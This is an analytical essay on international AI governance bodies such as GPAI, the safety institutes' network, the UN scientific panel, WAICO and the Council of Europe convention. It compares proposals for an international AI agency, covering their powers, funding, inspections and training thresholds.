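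### An early start that ended in a merger

In December 2018 Canada and France announced plans for an international panel on AI, loosely modelled on the IPCC. The United States feared that the panel would hold back American companies and was the last G7 country to agree to join. It opened in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), and its members were 14 countries and the European Union. It had no treaty. The OECD housed its small secretariat, and Canada and France paid for centres in Montreal and Paris that supported expert working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation.

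GPAI nearly doubled its membership to 29 by late 2022, but its mandate hardly changed. When chatbots made AI safety a subject for heads of government in 2023, Britain called a new summit at Bletchley Park and the G7 started its own talks on rules for developers. Neither Britain nor the G7 gave GPAI the main role. In July 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's work on AI in a partnership of 44 countries. GPAI largely ceased to be a separate organization, though the partnership kept its name.

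Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's census counted organizations as dead if they merged into another body. By that standard GPAI lasted four years, though the standard is a little harsh here because GPAI's experts kept working under the OECD. GPAI gained members but not authority, and governments that wanted something more ambitious built it elsewhere.

### The safety institutes change their name

Ten AI safety institutes and similar offices met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 to launch a network. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), they described the network as a forum for technical expertise and chose four areas to start with:

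- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- common practices for testing it
- shared approaches to interpreting the tests
- help for countries at every level of development to take part

All four commitments included the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and members promised to act only within their national mandates. They gave the network no budget of its own, no legal personality and no right to examine a company's models. The national institutes had the funding. Britain, for example, had set aside £100 million for the team that became its institute.

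The network's main early activity was joint testing. For the first exercise, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They looked at its academic knowledge, performance in several languages and tendency to make things up when summarising a text. A second exercise in early 2025 covered ten languages. A third, which the institutes reported on that July, dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. One part examined fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another cyberattacks.

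The institutes ran these exercises mainly to learn how to test, and did not issue verdicts on the models. This was sensible for a new network, because two laboratories can get different scores from the same model if they word the questions differently or give it more time. But it also meant the network never had to ask a reluctant company for access.

National politics then changed the network. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the members met in San Diego and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

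People who see the new name as a retreat can point to the missing word "safety" and to a change in how the network's work is described. In 2024 the institutes said they aimed to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest solutions. The British announcement in 2025 described the network's work as measuring what AI can do, stressed that public trust would help people adopt the technology, and did not mention risks. Measurement is a narrower job than reducing harm, and a government can support it without committing to act on a bad result.

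All ten members stayed in the network, which is some evidence that its technical core is durable. They include the United States, which left the IPCC and several other international bodies in the same period. If the network had insisted on keeping its 2024 language, it might have lost the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

The network has also kept working. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul, held alongside a major machine-learning conference. By then members had completed their first joint guidance, written for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose tests that fit the question, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, keep records and find errors. The institutes plan to work next on further guidance, particularly on agents.

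The institutes also still address dangerous capabilities. The Canadian institute, for instance, recommended that evaluators be as open as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help someone build chemical or biological weapons. The French institute advised evaluators with little time or money to ask first which decision a test is meant to inform and what result would change that decision.

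The French advice points to the network's main weakness, which is that it could not oblige anyone to act if its members found a model dangerous. Each institute would have to persuade its own government or the company concerned. The network's mandate has narrowed while its output has grown, so both readings of the new name are partly right. The technical reading has more support so far, because the network never had any authority to lose. Its members gave up an ambition but kept the staff and methods that a stronger body would need. The joint exercises did not test whether members would publish an embarrassing result about a leading American model, which would be harder.

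### Scientists without governments, and with them

The Bletchley Park summit produced another body that has lasted. Governments there backed a report on the science of AI safety, and Britain asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared in May 2024, followed by full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates between the full reports. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated advisers who could comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers had the final say.

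This process is much faster than the IPCC's line-by-line approval. The interim report took about six months. But a government that dislikes a finding can ignore it more easily, because it never agreed to it. The report also depends on Britain, whose AI Security Institute provides its secretariat.

The report was first written for a single summit and has since become a series. Its writers now have a larger task but no more authority, because they summarise evidence and do not recommend policies.

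In September 2024, governments agreed in the UN's Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. They settled the details in August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They produce a yearly report that can inform policy but must not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and others exchange views. Both deal only with non-military AI.

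The consensus soon weakened. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States considered the panel an overreach by the UN.

The first dialogue took place in July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the countries attending had never taken part in any discussion on AI before (allAfrica, 2026). On 22 November the panel released a brief on helping countries build their own expertise. The panel encouraged countries to test AI systems in their own languages, since models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles.

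The safety institutes had already run joint tests in ten languages, so the panel could spread the institutes' methods to countries outside their network, if those countries had people to use them. The UN's bodies are most useful for this kind of work, because the network's ten mostly rich members cannot speak for every country.

The panel and the dialogue depend on donations and on support from the UN Secretariat, which has been short of cash, because they have no dues of their own. Anyone may attend the dialogue, but it is of limited use to a country that can't afford to send a delegation.

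### A split vote and a one-year deadline

In late November 2026 a committee of the General Assembly voted on a Russian draft resolution about AI. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military uses of AI in development, and it addressed support for the panel and the dialogue. Although it would not oblige anyone to limit or inspect a model, it passed by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant put the abstentions at 42 and reported that the full Assembly would consider the draft in December.

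The countries that opposed it had different reasons. The United States thought the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before real talks on it had begun. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part in the second dialogue.

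The sponsors probably mattered too: Russia proposed the text with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. Russia's deputy envoy, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the result as a victory for countries that wanted a digital future not dictated by a few states and corporations.

Not all 57 opponents were necessarily against the panel itself. Mexico, which voted in favour, called for respect for the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue, and several opponents might have agreed with that. The vote did not shrink either mandate. But governments were already fighting over who would steer two bodies that cannot give orders, and they would fight harder over a body that could.

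A day or so earlier, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres had called for a multilateral framework for managing the risks of AI that would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted countries to develop it within a year. The allAfrica report described only a call to begin discussions.

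A year is short by the UN's record. About 22 months passed between the decision to create the dialogue and its first session, even though the dialogue has no power over anyone. Governments could write a non-binding framework in a year, but a treaty with independent inspectors would take much longer unless something made the United States and China want one. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

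Much of the summit concerned AI in poorer countries. Its final declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI there. Participants proposed that neighbouring countries share pools of AI chips. Some also urged support for an initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. These proposals could be the start of a bargain in which poorer countries get computing power in return for backing common safety rules. But the companies that build the most advanced models are mostly in countries that do not need that help, so the bargain would also have to offer those countries something.

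Two leaders suggested using access to customers instead. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said buyers should be able to cut off an AI system in an emergency, as a condition of the sale. President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted countries to open their markets only to companies that accepted the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security that France had promoted. Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of AI companies had signed it by then. The ozone treaties also used trade to bring in reluctant countries. The effect of such a rule would depend on who adopted it, because a developer could probably do without customers in Barbados but not so easily without those in the European Union.

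### The Shanghai treaty

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only one of these bodies with a treaty that creates an international organization devoted to AI. Two weeks after the first 29 countries signed, eight more did, including Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

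China has promoted WAICO mainly as a service to developing countries. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called it an answer to the call of the Global South. Guterres attended the signing and said the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has summarised the treaty's main articles. WAICO has only two organs, a Secretariat and a Council in which the member states take decisions. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies. Any state may apply to join, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

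The treaty covers civilian AI only. WAICO is supposed to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, help members train people, encourage open-source development and support the UN's work. It is also meant to "align and coordinate" members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. None of these functions includes inspecting a data centre, testing a model before release, licensing a developer or punishing a violation.

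### How WAICO would vote

WAICO's voting rules are stronger than its functions. Its Council can take decisions only if at least two thirds of all members attend. Members first try to reach consensus, and if that fails, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. These rules would make WAICO harder to block than the IPCC or the Conference on Disarmament.

The treaty enters into force after only three ratifications, so the Council could begin with very few members. The table shows what the rules imply for three members, for the original 29 signatories and for the 38 that had signed by November:

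| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes to pass a decision with a bare quorum | Votes to pass a decision if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives lower figures, 13 votes for 29 members and one vote for three. But with 20 of the 29 members present, two thirds is 13.3, so 13 votes would fall just short. With two of three members present, one vote would be enough only if the other member abstained and abstentions did not count as votes, which they usually do not. Abstentions would then lower the figures for larger meetings too. If eight of the 20 members abstained, eight of the remaining 12 could carry a decision.

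The underlying worry is still reasonable, because three early members could adopt the rules of procedure and financial regulations before most signatories had joined. Later members would have to accept these rules or win a two-thirds vote to change them. China would need the support of one of the other two early members to outvote the third.

Only China's ratification has been reported so far, so WAICO probably needs two more. If each of the other 37 signatories had an independent 10 percent chance of ratifying within a year, there would be a 90 percent chance that at least two would do so. Unlike the test ban treaty's negotiators, WAICO's chose a low threshold, and they risk opening an organization that few of its signatories have joined.

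### Who would pay, and for what

WAICO's members will pay annual dues on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, though the Council may also consider how developed a country is and what it can afford. The postal union assigns each country to a class, and dues range from 50 units for the top class to half a unit for the least developed countries.

If China paid 50 units and the other 37 signatories paid an average of three, the total would be 161 units, and China would pay about 31 percent of the budget. If WAICO spent as much as the OPCW, €83 million a year, China would owe about €26 million and a member in the lowest class about €260,000. China and most of the other members could afford these sums. WAICO's members have not asked for a professional inspectorate, but a shortage of dues would not by itself prevent them from having one.

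WAICO may also earn money from joint projects and accept contributions from other governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve these contributions, which must not distort the organization's aims. These sources of income could keep WAICO from depending on a few governments, but the rule on contributions would be hard to apply if a technology company made a large gift while WAICO was setting standards for its products.

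### Could WAICO grow anyway?

Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually produce binding rules without another treaty. The words "align and coordinate" are a weak basis for that, and a member that disliked a rule could argue that it had agreed only to cooperate.

WAICO seems more likely to grow through practice. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, notes in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that most members have limited technological capabilities. It leaves open whether WAICO will allow real variety or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards. A country that gets its models, training and technical advice through WAICO may find it easiest to adopt the standards that come with them. WAICO would then have considerable influence over how its members use AI, without any new legal power.

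WAICO's influence might extend to how a ministry in Lesotho or Laos buys software, but not to how a Chinese or American company trains its next model, which an inspectorate would need to oversee. China has signed, but the United States, the other leading developer of advanced AI, has not.

WAICO went from proposal to signature in about a year because its signatories took on little more than dues and a promise to cooperate. The coal and steel treaty was agreed about as quickly, even though it required France and West Germany to give up control of two important industries.

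### A convention on human rights

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires governments to ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other companies, each government can either apply the same duties or address the risks by other means. The treaty does not cover defence, and governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security.

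A party to the convention has legal duties but checks its own compliance. It must set up or designate an independent domestic body and report to a conference of the parties. The convention creates no international court or inspectors, so a frontier developer could train a dangerous model in a country that had ratified the convention without any foreign official having the right to inspect it.

The convention has also moved slowly. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, 20 months after signing, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, which lists no effective date for the EU. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, and Albania in June 2026.

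The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council. This rule is stricter than WAICO's but much easier to meet than the test ban treaty's. It guarantees that the first parties include some of the countries that wrote the convention, but not that they include a country that leads in AI.

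### Treaties without inspectors

| Body | Legal basis | Source of money | Authority | Change so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI | Political agreement | Mainly host governments | None | More members, then a merger |
| Network of institutes | Mission statement | National institutes | None | Narrower aims, more technical work |
| International AI Safety Report | Request from a summit | Mainly Britain | None | From one report to a series |
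| UN panel and dialogue | UN resolution | UN support and donations | None | Mandates unchanged, support divided |
| WAICO | Treaty | Members' dues and other income | Majority decisions on cooperation | More signatories, not yet fully operational |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty | Parties and the Council of Europe | Legal duties that parties check themselves | First ratifications |

None of these bodies began with strong powers, so they can't show whether a powerful AI agency would succeed. They do show that a treaty can create a body without giving it strong powers. WAICO has a treaty, two organs and a formula for dues, but its staff would have no more right to enter a data centre than the UN panel's staff.

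By late 2024, the American and British national institutes had tested some leading models before their release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. Those agreements gave the institutes more practical power to find dangers in advanced AI than WAICO's treaty would give its Secretariat. But the companies could end the cooperation, and the institutes would then need a law or a treaty to continue testing.

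A treaty still lets WAICO do things that a network cannot: employ permanent staff, require members to pay and take decisions over a minority's objections. If its members later agreed on inspections, they could assign them to WAICO, as governments assigned safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the IAEA. But the IAEA's Statute already described what inspectors could do, and two rival superpowers already belonged to the agency. WAICO's members would have to negotiate inspectors' powers and bring rival superpowers together as members.

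The network, by contrast, includes the United States and some of the most experienced testers, but not China, and nothing obliges its members to continue taking part. For this reason, some proposals for an AI agency would build on the network. As of August 2026, Kenya was the only country in the network that had also signed WAICO's treaty.

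## What do proposals for an international AI agency want on its first day?

People who propose an AI agency can give it any powers they like on paper, so each proposal shows what its author thinks the task requires and what they think governments would accept.

Six proposals describe how an agency would begin in enough detail to compare. Chesterman and Hall would start with whichever states are willing. Belfield would turn the network of safety institutes into an inspectorate over years or decades (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024). The legal scholar Jianyun Huang suggests starting with a broad treaty and adding firm duties later (*Should AI Be Organized?*, Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). Scholefield, Martin and Barten want a treaty under which safety institutes could trigger a pause in training (*International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025).

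The other two are more radical. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill would have governments together build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.

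| Proposal | Task | Powers at creation | Funding | First members | How it would grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chesterman and Hall | Evidence, testing standards, help for regulators | None over states or companies | Left open | Willing states, scientific institutions and companies | More members, eventually including the US and China |
| Belfield | Common safeguards, monitoring, wider access to AI | Few | Left open | Probably US allies, without China | Five phases, with inspections last |
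| Völkerrechtsblog | Safety standards, compliance checks, technology transfer | Those in a framework convention | Richer members pay into a technology fund | States in general | Protocols add duties |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Deciding when training is too risky | Institutes audit models, and states enforce pauses | Left open | Must include the US and China | Institutes revise the threshold and tests |
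| Scher and colleagues | Halting progress towards superintelligence | Monitoring of chips and training, with inspections | Dues from the governing council's members | The US and China | Three preparatory stages, then more members |
| Forethought | Building AGI jointly | Sole right to train frontier models among members | Members buy shares | The US and eight allies | Sale of shares, then new terms by 2045 |

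Half of the proposals leave open who would pay for the agency. They cover powers much more thoroughly than funding, even though unpaid dues have weakened several real institutions.

### Starting with whoever is willing

Chesterman and Hall think the main conflict over AI is between governments and companies, and only secondarily between the United States and China. All governments face a technology that private firms develop with little public oversight. Most cannot regulate the leading developers on their own and will import rules and tools designed elsewhere. Middle powers such as Britain, France, India, Japan and the Gulf states therefore have a reason to start an agency together.

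These countries could set up a useful agency. But few of them host a leading developer, so the agency would need companies' permission to examine their best models.

Both authors worked with the UN's advisory body on AI. In its September 2024 final report, the body declined to recommend an AI agency for the time being. It proposed lighter arrangements, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a small office in the UN Secretariat. It also said that governments might need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

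By July 2026 Chesterman and Hall considered the risks "no longer speculative", citing AI agents, security vulnerabilities and disruption to jobs. The agency they want would still lack the verification and enforcement powers that the advisory body had reserved for a worse situation, so their views have changed more on when to start an agency than on how strong it should be.

Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith had made a similar proposal in 2018, for an international AI organization that would begin informally, as a place to discuss policy and set non-binding standards. Governments have since created much of what they proposed, but across the OECD, the institutes' network and the UN rather than in one organization.

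In an essay on Völkerrechtsblog, Huang argues for a treaty from the start because no one has to follow non-binding standards. A framework convention would create the organization. Separate bodies would handle shared computing power and the testing of advanced models, each with its own protocol and voting rules. The essay appeared eight days after the first countries signed the Shanghai organization's treaty, which leaves out the compliance checks Huang wants.

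### Chips first, inspectors last

The strong powers in Belfield's plan come at the end. National institutes would first test new models, then share methods and data through their network. Governments would use AI summits to turn the results into common safeguards. The agency would next check whether companies had kept their promises, at first only by seeing whether they had published the promised documents. Inspectors would visit data centres only in the fifth phase.

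Belfield puts inspections last because disputes over them have often blocked agreements. Soviet objections to inspectors held up arms control for years, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets.

A second agreement would give countries a reason to cooperate with this modest agency. The countries in that agreement would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield thinks only five producers would need to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A registry of chips could start with reports from six companies. Stockpiling would not help an excluded country for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

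The agency could start with few powers because its members would already control something other countries needed. But Belfield expects China to stay outside because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to existing chip controls and American fears of espionage. The plan might work well on countries that buy chips but much less well on China, the country most determined to make its own.

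### A halt that begins with two countries

The draft by Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council, which could admit other countries later. A technical body would do the daily work. Training runs that use more than 10²² arithmetic operations would need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to *Summary* (2026), a short version of the draft from MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues work.

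Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them to monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so an unmonitored cluster this small could do only limited harm.

This protection would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a developer could match a model trained at today's legal limit with about 4 × 10²¹ operations, too few to require monitoring. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. In an emergency, the technical body's director could tighten the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days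 unless the council approved it.

They argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained such a model, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. Delay would also leave more chips to find, and perhaps secret government data centres.

Even so, they do not expect governments to accept all this at once. They describe a gradual approach to the treaty:

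1. The United States and China renounce first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
2. They exchange confidential yearly reports and notify each other before major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify what chips are doing.
4. They put the full agreement into effect.

Two further stages cover research into safe superintelligence and, eventually, its development. Cooperation in this plan grows before the agency exists, rather than through the agency as in Belfield's. The stages have no dates, which is a serious gap because the plan's authors think delay could ruin it.

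The draft also makes its most important safeguard, the challenge inspection, easy to block. Any party could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. At the OPCW, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of the council objects.

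Other checks would partly make up for this. Inspectors would have continuing access to declared facilities, each of the two countries would gather its own intelligence, and a veto would arouse suspicion. The council's members would pay the agency's whole regular budget, so at first either country could cripple it by withholding its dues.

### Who would order a pause?

Scholefield and colleagues would let training continue unless safety institutes found the risk unacceptable. Their abstract describes a network of institutes with authority to pause development. In their detailed recommendations, however, the institutes would only judge the risk, and governments would have to stop the developer. A government could ignore a finding against its own leading developer, though it would be breaking a treaty.

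The institutes would also have to rely on immature tests. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. When results were unclear, training would continue if the institutes had to prove danger, but stop if the developer had to prove safety. Scholefield and colleagues lean towards the stricter rule, saying the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable.

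One paper proposes letting the institutes set the amount of computation at which audits begin. The proposals it reviews would start regulating models at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

Their treaty would need both the United States and China, but the institutes' network has no Chinese member. They cite research identifying five Chinese institutions that together do similar work, so China might be able to take part without first creating a new institute. In the meantime, they want governments to require companies to report accidents and cloud providers to know who is using their computers. They admit that the public may demand more only after AI has caused concrete harm.

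### A temporary deal on American terms

Members of MacAskill's project would build the technology they want to control, which would reverse the usual aim of an AI agency. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop training frontier models outside the project and hire one or more companies to train much larger ones inside it. MacAskill argues that a large enough lead would let them slow down at dangerous moments.

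Forethought models its proposal on Intelsat, which began quickly on interim terms that favoured the United States. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other founders 15 percent between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10 percent, and other investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. Companies could own shares but not vote.

The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model for others to download, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States might reach two thirds of the votes by itself. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and only voting shares counted, it would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent of the votes. The founders' agreement would then be the only voting check, and the draft treaty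 in *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026), another posting of the same note, omits that requirement.

There would be physical checks too. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder would have a switch that could shut down the data centres. MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse to accept these switches.

The members would agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. An interim deal is easier to reach because governments do not have to settle everything at once. But Intelsat's partners won better terms partly because they were becoming able to build their own satellites. Members of this project would have promised not to build rival models, so they would need other leverage, such as the Dutch machines that make advanced chips.

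MacAskill presents all this as work in progress and has since become more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may lead companies to make AI safe.

### Waiting for an event

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht thinks most such plans come too early. The United States can regulate its own developers and wants little from other countries on AI. Verification would expose secrets that both great powers guard closely. Middle powers have little leverage, and many have not noticed how much is at stake. Leicht observes that when the United States sorted countries into three tiers for access to its AI chips, few in the lower tiers resisted much.

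Negotiations also move slowly compared with how fast AI develops. The European Union's AI Act began as a technical law on a minor subject. Once AI became politically important, senior politicians reopened earlier compromises and the law nearly failed. Leicht expects the same to happen to any treaty whose negotiators start before governments understand the technology. The Act still passed, so such a treaty could also pass despite a change in priorities.

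Leicht's main example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Britain, the United States and Japan had continued an expensive naval race after the First World War. Leicht says they stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

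The talks took only twelve weeks. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had opened them with a detailed plan that named ships to be scrapped. This supports Leicht's advice to have proposals ready "in the drawer". They should be short and divided into parts that leaders at an emergency summit can adopt separately. After a major AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, leaders might adopt the part about warning one another within a day and leave the part about joint testing for later.

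The naval treaty is a less useful guide to starting an agency because it did not create one. Battleships took years to build in large shipyards, so the five powers could monitor one another without inspectors. A training run is much easier to hide. The treaty also did not limit the number of smaller warships, and the navies competed in building cruisers instead.

Leicht's other main example, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, is a better guide. Governments negotiated it in response to a specific danger, but they relied on the IAEA, which was 58 years old and already employed trained inspectors, to check Iran's compliance. If leaders reach a similar deal on AI at an emergency summit, they will need an organization that is ready to carry it out almost immediately. This is a strong reason to build a modest agency before the emergency, even if Leicht is right about when governments will grant it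 powers.

Events in 2026 support part of Leicht's argument. Leicht thought a Chinese initiative without strong American backing would very likely fail, because other countries would not risk losing access to American chips and models. Yet 38 countries had signed the Shanghai treaty by November, and the UN held its first dialogue on AI without a disaster to prompt it. Neither initiative can restrain a leading developer, though, and few of the treaty's signatories have much to lose by joining.

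Belfield's plan has had a similar record. The institutes have tested models and formed a network, as the first two phases required. The third phase relied on AI summits to produce common safeguards, but Leicht notes that the summits lost Britain's focus on safety when France took over as host. So far, governments have been willing to create AI bodies in calm times but not to give them power over the most important companies. Guterres has asked for a framework within a year. Leicht will have been too pessimistic if governments agree by late 2027, without a crisis, to binding outside tests of advanced models.

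### Several bodies instead of one

Some scholars doubt that AI needs a central agency. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect overlapping bodies with no single one in charge. Climate policy works this way, with separate treaties, scientific panels, funds and clubs of countries.

They give three reasons why this suits AI. Governments need to make progress on several problems at once, from understanding the science to limiting military uses. Governments can choose different members for different jobs, with every country helping to share the benefits and a smaller group handling sensitive tests. And they can start with non-binding agreements while treaties are not yet feasible.

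The drawbacks are gaps between the bodies, duplicated work and competition. A government that dislikes one forum can turn to another or create a rival. Klein and Patrick cite cyberspace as a warning of how badly disputes between major powers can divide such a system.

The forecast has held up well, including its less welcome part. The institutes' network and the Shanghai organization each lack one of the two leading AI powers, and no body is responsible for coordinating them.

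In 2020, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp were less certain about whether to centralize. They thought a central organization would have more political weight and spare governments from attending many forums, but would be slow to create and might adapt badly. Locking in a poor central body could be worse than having several separate ones. They advised watching whether the separate bodies began to coordinate on their own or proved inadequate. Maas's 2025 book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, examines the design of the wider system at greater length.

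Having a few overlapping bodies does little harm for sharing evidence or training officials, but it is much riskier for limiting AI training, which needs nearly identical rules everywhere.

### Planning how a limit would end

Governments that agree to limit AI will also want to know when they can stop. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed nine treaties, including the naval treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty itself. They mostly cover what happens when one country wants to leave early. The naval treaty let any of its five powers end it for all of them after an initial term, by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

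A good condition for relaxing a limit should reflect the real danger and be easy to verify, but these aims conflict. Everyone can tell when ten years have passed, but the passage of time isn't evidence that AI has become safe. A panel of experts could judge safety more directly, but governments might dispute its verdict and companies would try to influence it.

Finke therefore recommends limits for a fixed period and a new organization, founded at the start, to specify the conditions for relaxing them afterwards. To do this, the organization would need researchers more than inspectors on its first day, and this organization could start small even if the treaty were strict.

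Finke would let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members would need time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice and make a departing country give up or disable its large chip clusters. Their rule would make it harder to leave and race ahead, but also make governments more nervous about joining.

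### Politics or the task?

If the American and Chinese leaders announced that they would both accept AI inspectors, many of these disagreements would shrink. Chesterman and Hall would no longer need to start without the two countries, Belfield would have less reason to exclude China, and Leicht would lose the main argument for waiting. Scher and colleagues could shorten their preparatory stages, though they would still have to test their verification methods.

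The proposals would still differ on what the inspectors should do. If inspectors found a company preparing a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the draft by Scher and colleagues would require them to stop it, because the run would be ten times the legal limit. Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, the run could go ahead if it was below the institutes' threshold or if the institutes judged its risks acceptable. In Belfield's system, which starts from a threshold of 10²⁶, the company would not have to give notice of the run.

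MacAskill would forbid members to train frontier models outside the joint project, but would want the project to train models three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Scher and colleagues think no one yet knows how to make superintelligence safe and that the halt may have to last for decades, whereas MacAskill's project would eventually build superintelligence. Even if the United States and China trusted each other completely, they would still have to decide which of these tasks to give an agency.

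## Which tasks of an AI agency need powers and money from the start?

Supporters of an AI agency mostly have six tasks in mind for it: assessing the science, developing shared testing methods, collecting incident reports, inspecting data centres and developers, ordering a halt to training, and running a joint laboratory. The table gives the minimum each task needs to be useful. The staff and money figures are rough estimates based on existing bodies, except those for inspection, which come from the calculation below.

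| Task | Least legal power | Least staff and money | Least membership | Effect of a smaller version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | None | 10 staff, $3 million a year, volunteer authors | A dozen governments, including rivals | Helps |
| Shared testing | Contracts with developers | 20 testers, mostly on loan, $5 million a year | Two or three national institutes | Helps, but a good result can mislead |
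| Incident reporting | A promise of confidentiality | 10 staff, $3 million a year | A few leading developers | Helps, but totals can mislead |
| Inspection | Entry to any declared site the agency chooses | About 110 staff, $33 million a year | Countries with the largest clusters | Misleads if hosts choose the sites |
| Halt | Orders that governments must enforce | Few staff beyond the inspectorate | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Buys some time, or misleads |
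| Joint laboratory | Access to models for safety research, limits on rivals for building AI | About $60 million in the first year for safety research, billions for building AI | One or two funders and a willing developer | Helps safety research, does little for a race |

### Assessment, testing and incident reports

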